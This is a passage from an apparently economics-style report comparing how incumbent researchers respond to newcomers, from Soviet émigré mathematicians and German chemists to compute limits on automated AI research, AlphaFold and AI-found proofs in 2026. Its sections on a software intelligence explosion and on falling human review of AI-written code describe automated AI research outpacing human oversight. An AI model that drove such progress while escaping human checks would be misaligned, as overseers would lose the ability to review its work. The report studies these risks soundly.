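The table compares how people already in a field and people new to it responded in each case.

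| Case | People already in the field | People new to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians arrive | Published less and moved to other topics | Avoided the newcomers' topics |
| Émigré chemists arrive | No clear gain in patents | Entered the émigrés' fields |
| Quotas keep scientists away | Patented less | Fewer scientists worked in the affected fields |
| Star life scientists die | Collaborators published less | Outsiders entered |

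Part of the contrast between mathematics and chemistry arises because the economists counted different groups. The decline in mathematics was among incumbents, while the growth in chemistry came from new entrants. Moser and colleagues point out that the two studies largely agree about incumbents. This difference in who was counted is the best-tested explanation for the contrast, because the chemistry study measured both groups. But it doesn't explain why beginners in the two fields responded in opposite ways, since Borjas and Doran also studied new mathematicians and found that they avoided the newcomers' topics.

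The job market may explain the difference between mathematics and chemistry. American mathematics departments had a nearly fixed number of posts, so a student who chose a Soviet-style topic would compete with the émigrés for few vacancies. Chemists could also work in industry. Arnold Weissberger, who had not found a university post in Britain, went to work for Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York, where he and a colleague patented photographic chemicals. Since companies can expand profitable research, an émigré's success there may create jobs for beginners.

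Economists on both sides find this sort of explanation plausible. Borjas and Doran thought the outcome might have differed outside universities, and Moser and colleagues suggest that limits on capacity affected the American mathematicians more than the inventors. But neither study tests the idea directly. A test could compare émigrés who joined companies with those who joined universities, or fields where jobs were growing with fields where they were not.

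The timing in chemistry fits the explanation only loosely. The émigrés arrived during the Depression, when jobs were scarce, and the largest increases in patenting came in the 1950s and early 1960s. Growing industrial employment could explain the delay, but so could the time it takes to train students.

The difference between papers and patents may also matter because journal space is limited, while a patent office can grant a patent to every application that qualifies. Inventors still compete, because whoever patents an invention first can stop others from using it. Moser and colleagues did not count papers by American chemists, so their study cannot show whether the émigrés crowded those chemists out of journals while patents increased. The choice of measure cannot by itself explain why beginners chose different topics, although young mathematicians may have avoided Soviet topics partly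 because they expected more competition for journal space.

The studies also cover different lengths of time, 17 years after 1992 for mathematics and 37 years after 1933 for chemistry. This difference does not explain why the two cases moved in opposite directions for so long. If newcomers first crowd people out and later attract them, a short study would find only the crowding out. But the émigré chemists' co-inventors began to patent much more in the émigrés' fields after 1940, within about a decade of the first dismissals, while the share of beginning mathematicians choosing Soviet-style topics was still falling 15 years after the influx. Those topics may have recovered later.

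The newcomers also entered fields of different strength. Before 1933, American inventors had been less active in the émigré chemists' fields than in the comparison fields, and universities may have been readier to hire refugees in subjects where the country was weak. In a weak field, newcomers bring more unfamiliar knowledge and compete with fewer people. The Soviet mathematicians, by contrast, entered fields where Americans already wrote more than a third of the papers. But weak fields might have caught up without refugees, and none of these studies tests whether initial strength caused the different responses.

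## Laboratories, money, compute and reviewers as limits on research

The studies of the mathematicians and the chemists leave open how much posts and laboratories matter. In other episodes, the number of researchers changed while buildings and budgets stayed the same, or the reverse. These episodes give some idea of which inputs a research community can replace quickly.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

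German and Austrian universities lost many of their scientists after 1933 and many of their buildings in the Second World War. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares the two losses. He listed the scientists in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven points between 1926 and 1980, and counted their papers in leading journals. The bombing, like the dismissals, hit some departments harder than others. British crews flew mostly at night, when they could hardly aim, and from late 1940 they also attacked city centres, so Waldinger treats the damage to a particular department as luck.

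In the 2016 published version, Waldinger found that when a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and the drop persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. In his earlier working version, bombed departments had caught up by 1961. By 1970 they were slightly ahead of the others in some estimates, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

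By then the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output by about 9,600 papers in leading journals, or a third. The bombing had reduced output by about 1,000 papers, or 6 percent of output since 1944. Only about 1,200 of the 9,600 lost papers were ones the dismissed scientists would have written themselves. Smaller departments explain some of the rest, but Waldinger's main explanation is that departments that had lost good scientists went on to hire weaker ones. It was harder for a university to attract good scientists after the best had left than to rebuild a laboratory once it had the money.

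Taken at face value, the two short-run effects give buildings a weight of about 0.2 in producing research (0.05 out of a combined 0.25). This weight is α in the Cobb-Douglas formula, so newcomers would help incumbents if the spillover φ were above 0.2. But the comparison is biased towards people, because the dismissed scientists were better than average, buildings are only one of the things scientists need, and departments had already had five years to make repairs by 1950, the first post-war year Waldinger observed. In a summary for general readers, Waldinger also cautions that research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators.

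### When money arrives before people

Governments can increase research budgets much faster than universities can train scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending pays salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to higher pay. Much of any additional money therefore goes to higher pay rather than more research. If a budget spent entirely on salaries rises by 10 percent and pay rises by 3 percent, the budget buys about 7 percent more research time. Counting only the money would overstate the gain by more than 40 percent. Goolsbee estimates that the usual calculations overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

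He found that government research spending raised the pay of physicists and aeronautical engineers in particular, because much of the money was for defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's article on his findings, adds that mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. Companies without government money still had to match the higher salaries, so public spending crowded out some private research.

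Later studies are more favourable to public spending. Enrico Moretti and two colleagues studied OECD countries over 23 years and found that public spending on defence research led companies to spend more on research themselves, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank. Part of that increase could still be higher pay for researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoid this problem by measuring results instead of spending. They found that increasing American public funding for non-defence research raised innovation and business productivity in the long run, when more people have had time to become scientists.

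*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that annual spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The increase was 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, but 66 percent after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose about 6 percent more than consumer prices, a modest short-run sign of the effect Goolsbee described.

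The extra money did not clearly increase research output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing as steadily as before, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that the papers may have become better. They think slower growth in spending would have achieved more.

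One reason is that rapid expansion is disruptive. If disruption grows with the square of the number of laboratories that open at once, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes only five. Another reason is that a field needs many recruits while it is growing and fewer once it stops. Suppose 5 percent of a field's 1,000 researchers leave each year, so it normally recruits 50. To reach 1,200 within a year it must recruit 250, but only 60 the year after to stay at that size.

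Something similar happened in medical research. While the budget was doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates), but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. About half of the foreign postdocs had degrees from abroad. Congress then held the budget roughly constant. By 2007 it bought about 11 percent less research than in 2004, and the young researchers hired during the boom had to compete for fewer grants.

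### When more researchers cannot make up for compute

Automated AI research is most likely to run short of compute, because researchers test many of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. A million automated researchers at the company would have to share the same machines.

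The consequences depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute. Let *L* be research labour and *K* compute, both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weights, the output is:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

*Y* = 1 / (½/*K* + ½/*L*)

This is the same as a project with two steps, thinking and running experiments, that take equally long and cannot overlap. If ten times the labour makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, and the laboratory completes 1.82 times as many projects. With unlimited labour the thinking takes no time, but the experiments take half the original time, so output can at most double.

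| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.31 | 3.76 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | No limit |

The rows differ much more at a thousandfold increase than at a tenfold one, so evidence from ordinary staffing changes is a poor guide to what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

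Crowding out is also much stronger when σ is low. Suppose AI researchers do the same work as human ones and spillovers are zero. After a tenfold increase in labour, an additional researcher adds 32 percent as much as before the increase if σ is 1, but only 3 percent as much if σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, an additional unit of compute becomes 3.3 times as valuable.

AI companies can buy more compute, so it is not really fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With σ at 0.5, a company whose compute grew that fast could reach 6.6 times today's output after a year, compared with twice today's output if its compute stayed fixed. The number of copies of an AI system could still grow much faster than the supply of chips.

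A similar limit could exist within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider what would happen if AI could improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model. If two necessary processes use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the two together become only 1.82 times as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

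### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the compute and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have used much more compute per researcher as a result. In the model, compute per researcher rises by σ percent when pay rises by one percent relative to the price of compute. The 27 yearly observations give a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so additional researchers could largely make up for missing compute.

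But researchers may have to test their ideas on models almost as large as the company's biggest, in which case each experiment needs more compute as the biggest models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of these frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more frontier experiments.

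The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. The companies in the study spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the input is compute itself, they bought much more of something that had become cheap, so it probably replaces labour. But if the input is frontier experiments, they spent more on something that had become expensive, so they probably could not do without it.

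The data cannot show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no information about how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio is also doubtful, since the other estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as training, although it may define experiments differently. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over time.

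The higher estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but a σ below 1 would mean that fixed compute eventually limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

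### Whether fixed compute would stop an acceleration

Much of the debate about σ concerns a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an ever faster pace without additional hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Eth argue that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They assumed a σ of 1, which means that compute sets no absolute limit. Davidson examined that assumption in Forethought's follow-up, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

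Sceptics at the research group Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that figure would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers there were. Davidson says that estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

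Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also usually measure responses over a short time. Given longer, companies can reorganise their work around plentiful labour, and fast AI systems might do so within weeks. The figures describe the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Above all, Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible, because plentiful researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the failures early. This last argument rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers.

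Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same hardware. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will achieve as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

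Later work has weakened his reply about large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement in algorithms came from using more compute. Some innovations save little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones, so the measured gain from them grows as models grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. Two of these innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Progress could therefore have continued despite fewer frontier experiments because compute was growing, and it might slow if compute stopped growing.

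*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers and compute increased together, so estimates of software progress may include gains that depended on more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion look more likely, but also ignored innovations that only help in large models, which makes it look less likely.

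Other evidence suggests that useful ideas often need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight advanced chips. However, that half may not account for half of the progress, particularly if two innovations account for most of it. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, sees a key disagreement over whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

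Even without an absolute limit, fixed compute could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show this for the Cobb-Douglas case. They define the returns to research, *r*, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. An *r* of 1 means that doubling the inputs doubles efficiency, and an explosion requires an *r* above 1. They estimate that OpenAI's compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, so combined inputs grow at about 1.15. Efficiency grows at 1.1, which makes *r* about 0.96.

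If compute stops growing, only labour, which makes up a third of the inputs, can still grow, and the effective return falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates of *r*, based on numbers of published papers, are centred above 1 but also fall below 1 after the same adjustment. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, a tenfold gain a year, would raise *r* to 2 and the adjusted figure to 0.67, still below 1. With a smaller weight on compute, the adjusted figure could exceed 1.

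Ho and Whitfill think researchers can learn little more from existing data. They propose an experiment, much like a medical trial, that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. This would replace guesses about σ with experimental evidence. The main difficulty is that testing ideas at the scale of the largest models would require the compute of a leading AI company.

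### How well AI chooses experiments

If AI systems choose experiments better than people do, the same computers can support more research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The system under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human result served as the baseline.

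They express the results as a compute multiplier. A system that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. If the gain carried over to the companies' own research, it would raise the limit in the example with σ at 0.5 from 2 to 4.6 times today's output.

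The best systems' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the supply of chips doubles about every seven months. But the quality of the systems' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures differ because a system gets a high multiplier for reaching the expert's score early, even if it improves little afterwards.

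Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments, which bears directly on σ. They had an older model, Opus 5.0, think at length while its experiments ran. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, at 53 percent higher total cost. The direction of the effect fits Davidson's view, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

Frontier research is harder than these tasks in ways that probably matter. Researchers at AI companies often have no reliable score to tell them whether an idea works. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. The test also used a single chip, so it measured how much time better choices save on small experiments,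 and the lessons may not apply to very large models.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may simply have rewarded skilful use of known methods.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested a harder kind of choice, in which AI agents had to rank proposed experiments before seeing any results. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment each agent wrote down. The contrast with TasteVal suggests that AI systems are better at learning from a series of results than at judging in advance what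 is worth trying.

### Reviewers and other people who check the work

More experiments and more code also mean more for people to check. The NIH ran into this problem when its budget stopped growing. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for its main research grants rose by 18 percent, while awards fell by 19 percent. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by Freeman and Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that scientists who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals, which overburdened the reviewers. The article also raises the concern that scientists would choose safer topics to please the review panels.

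AI has had a similar effect on programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double their output within a year. The company measures output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total was 3.1 times as high, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

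The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also read less carefully. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and reviewers still approved about half without any comment. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, these shares imply that the number with a human comment rose by about 70 percent, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Careful reading therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, as one would expect if AI-written code cannot replace a reviewer's attention.

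The company avoided a worse backlog by letting AI do much of the reviewing, but delays still grew. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones by the same developer. Researchers found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the measure misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, because developers could use the tools without limit.

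Human review has declined less uniformly in AI developers' own public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active contributors must account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

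## What has happened where AI already does research

AI already does research in several fields, so researchers can look there directly for the effects that economists found after human researchers arrived. Structural biologists have had an AI system that does part of their work since 2021. In 2026, AI proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. AI companies also use their own models to develop new models. Structural biology provides the best evidence because its AI system arrived unexpectedly and the field has had the most time to respond.

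### Structural biologists after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure, that determines what it can do. Structural biologists find these structures by experiment, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and recording how it scatters X-rays. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the early 1970s, structural biologists have found about 130,000 different structures.

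Computer scientists had long tried to predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids alone. In a contest held every two years, the judges considered a score of 90 as good as an experimental result, but until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, averaged nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor AlphaFold2, which economists usually call AlphaFold, averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

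AlphaFold's release comes close to a natural experiment. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) chose AlphaFold as a case study because nobody had anticipated its performance and anyone could use it for free. It also does only one task, so it is clear whose work it might replace.

AlphaFold's closest competitors were the laboratories that wrote other prediction programs. They were in much the same position as the Americans who worked on Soviet topics, but the evidence about them is thin. Hill and Stein cite Cavalli (2024), who found that prediction laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists. The hiring shows that these laboratories adapted, but not whether they went on to produce more or less.

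Experimenters had reason to worry too, and some grant and paper reviewers apparently thought AlphaFold had made experiments redundant. Hill and Stein looked for signs of this in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before publishing it. They counted 61,638 protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number of new experimental structures did not noticeably fall after AlphaFold's release, nor did the number of papers reporting them in leading journals. Experimenters also showed little sign of moving to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, as they might have if it had made experiments on other proteins pointless.

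Many researchers used AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. X-ray data alone do not fully determine a protein's structure, and the calculation is faster and more accurate if it starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Unusual proteins often had no such match, but an AlphaFold prediction can serve as the starting structure. For proteins without a similar known structure, the chance that researchers used a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's work. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures in this group used a starting point derived from AlphaFold.

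So AlphaFold helped the experimenters, and there is no sign that it displaced them. But Hill and Stein had no comparison group for the total number of structures, which might have grown faster without AlphaFold. And because researchers typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data, many structures from 2021 and 2022 came from projects that began before AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein add that tenured experts may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, even if their time would be better spent on something else.

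The count of structures is also weak evidence about students. After the Soviet influx, the clearest losses were among young mathematicians, and beginners were still turning away from Soviet topics 15 years later. A similar change among young structural biologists would show up only slowly in the archive.

Researchers who were already ahead seem to have gained most from AlphaFold. Yu (2026) found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and that the gap in citations between the most-cited and least-cited researchers widened. Few American mathematicians gained from the Soviet émigrés because an émigré could work with only a few people, but AlphaFold's benefits seem to have been uneven even without that limit.

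### Which proteins researchers chose

Experimenters who keep producing as much as before may still change what they work on. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) studied this by comparing proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured coverage, the share of the chain that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They used an equation much like the one Borjas and Doran fitted to mathematicians, with coverage in place of overlap. They allowed proteins with different histories to follow different trends, because well-covered proteins often have well-studied relatives and might have attracted more research anyway.

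Protein structure predictions were expected to have two opposing effects on experiments, which resemble crowding out and spillovers. An experiment that would reveal only a protein's basic shape loses much of its value once a good prediction exists. But a prediction makes other experiments cheaper, such as those that test how the protein moves or how a drug binds to it.

Hill and Stein instead compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold with those that did not, to see how AlphaFold affected biologists who use structures but do not produce them. Only 8 percent of about 570,000 important proteins had one. The predictions added little for these proteins but a great deal for the rest. A third approach, described in the online review *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, compares AlphaFold users with similar researchers who did not use it.

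| Groups compared | Research counted | Difference after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins with full and with no coverage | All experimental structures | +41% |
| Proteins with full and with no coverage | Further structures of solved proteins | +64% |
| Proteins with full and with no coverage | First structures of unsolved proteins | No increase |
| Proteins without and with an earlier structure | Biology papers about the protein | +16 to 25% |
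| Proteins without and with an earlier structure | Early tests of possible drugs | No clear change |
| AlphaFold users and similar non-users | Experimental structures | +45 to 49% |

These are all differences between groups, so they do not show how much total research changed. Suppose laboratories deposit 1,000 structures a year, half of fully covered proteins and half of uncovered ones. If they shift 85 from the second group to the first, the numbers become 585 and 415. The first group is now 41 percent larger, but the total is still 1,000. Since Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total, much of the 41 percent may reflect this kind of shift. Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold increased experimental activity, but their comparison is better evidence that AlphaFold redirected that activity.

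Studies disagree even on whether experimenters shifted toward or away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. According to Hill and Stein, Qian (2026) found that they turned away from these proteins, especially if few other researchers needed the structure. Mohnen and Gans found more work on well-predicted proteins, but all of the increase came from further structures of proteins that someone had already solved. Both results could be right if researchers saw less reason to find a protein's basic shape and more reason to study it in detail.

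A study's count of further structures could also change considerably depending on how it treats near-identical ones. A single team sometimes deposits hundreds of these on the same day. Hill and Stein kept only one from each such batch, which removed more than a quarter of the archive.

Mohnen and Gans also found that the increase was clear for cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze many copies of a protein and image them with an electron microscope, but not for X-ray crystallography. X-ray researchers used starting structures much more often after AlphaFold, which probably made their work easier, but their output did not clearly increase.

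The larger output of AlphaFold users is the weakest evidence in the table. Yu found that productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so they might have deposited more structures even without it. Matching each user with a similar non-user removes only the differences that appear in the records.

For other biologists, AlphaFold seems to have removed an obstacle. Andrea Pauli's team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold then predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody knew. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

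Hill and Stein found that papers about newly predicted proteins increased by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers about proteins with known structures, and by more towards the end of the period. The new papers were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests it caused at least part of the increase. But biologists have limited time, so some of this research probably replaced work on other proteins.

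The data show no clear increase in the number of compounds drug researchers tested on the newly predicted proteins in the first three years. But the data are noisy and miss many tests by companies, which often keep them private. Hill and Stein think researchers need to learn more about what these proteins do before they can use them as drug targets. If they are right, AlphaFold sped up one step of drug discovery, and the next step then limited progress.

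### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

Hao, Xu, Li and Evans have raised the broader concern that AI increases the output of individual scientists while narrowing the range of topics science as a whole covers. AI systems learn from existing data, so they often work best on problems that many people have already studied. Each scientist may gain by choosing such a problem, but if many do, they will neglect other problems.

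This idea is hard to test by comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't, because the two groups may have had different interests to begin with. AlphaFold's sudden release gives a better test, although the results conflict. Mohnen and Gans found that after the release, newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones with known structures. Laboratories produced more structures showing a known protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, and fewer that were the first in their family or folded in a new way.

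*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, by contrast, reports that AlphaFold users worked on more novel proteins than comparable non-users. Across the Protein Data Bank, a long decline in the study of novel proteins also stopped after AlphaFold's release. This is consistent with Mohnen and Gans's result if something else made researchers more adventurous at the same time, but it is hard to reconcile with a large narrowing effect.

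The evidence on other biologists points more clearly towards broadening, since Hill and Stein found a shift to less-studied proteins. The difference makes sense because biologists who need a structure can now choose from nearly all known proteins, while experimenters, who produce structures, gain most from AlphaFold where its predictions are already good.

Mohnen and Gans are concerned about the experimenters because experimental results become training data for later AI systems. The structure of a protein unlike those already solved would be especially useful, but the laboratory that solves it pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to whoever builds or uses the next system. Laboratories may therefore do too little of this work even if each chooses sensibly.

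### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics allows the most direct comparison with the Soviet influx, although AI's effects on it are much more recent. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

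By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Soviet émigrés were concentrated in a few fields, so Borjas and Doran could compare mathematicians who were more exposed to them with those who were less exposed. If AI now contributes to half of all papers, a similar study of AI would need to find kinds of problems that AI is still much better at than others.

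The disclosure figure also does not show how much AI did, which could be anything from suggesting a reference to finding the main argument. It does not show whether mathematicians who use AI publish more than before, or whether others publish less.

The evidence about mathematicians' own careers is still mostly anecdotal. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most enjoys solving hard problems and being the first to do so. He now fears for the future of the field. Only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem, so AI can take this part of the work away from people even if no jobs are lost.

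Tsimerman has announced that he is temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, although he remains a professor in Toronto. In his medal lecture, he predicted that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. After 1990, by contrast, young mathematicians were the most likely to stop publishing. But Tsimerman chose to leave, and one person's choice is not evidence of a general trend.

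Other mathematicians object to how AI companies choose problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that the companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the aim is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

This argument also affects how to measure the results. Borjas and Doran counted papers and citations, and by those measures a proof found by AI is a gain for mathematics. These measures overstate the gain if mathematicians learn little from the proof, and they could also miss a loss. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose their direct experience of understanding. Tao is more optimistic in the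 same article and expects mathematics to look and feel very different soon.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lets mathematicians decide whether to use AI, but asks them to take responsibility for keeping the discipline healthy. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* says the declaration calls for careful disclosure of AI use and for human authorship. It also warns that mathematicians could lose control of their research agenda if technical feasibility or commercial interests determine what they study.

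That would be the opposite of what happened after the Soviet influx, when Americans moved away from the newcomers' topics. Mathematicians might instead move towards problems that AI can help with, or avoid them because they expect AI to solve them first. Economists could find out which with the field classification that Borjas and Doran used. First papers by new mathematicians would be especially informative, because beginners need no retraining.

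Hiring data may give an earlier signal than changes in research topics. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs was already unusually high in 1991, very soon after the Soviet restrictions ended, while the change in topics took years to become clear. A similar rise in unemployment now would be a warning sign, but economists would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of university budgets.

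### Progress at AI companies

At AI companies, the newcomers are the companies' own models and the incumbents are the human researchers who build them. Most of the available data measure the combined output of people and AI, so they can show whether total progress has sped up but not how much each group contributed.

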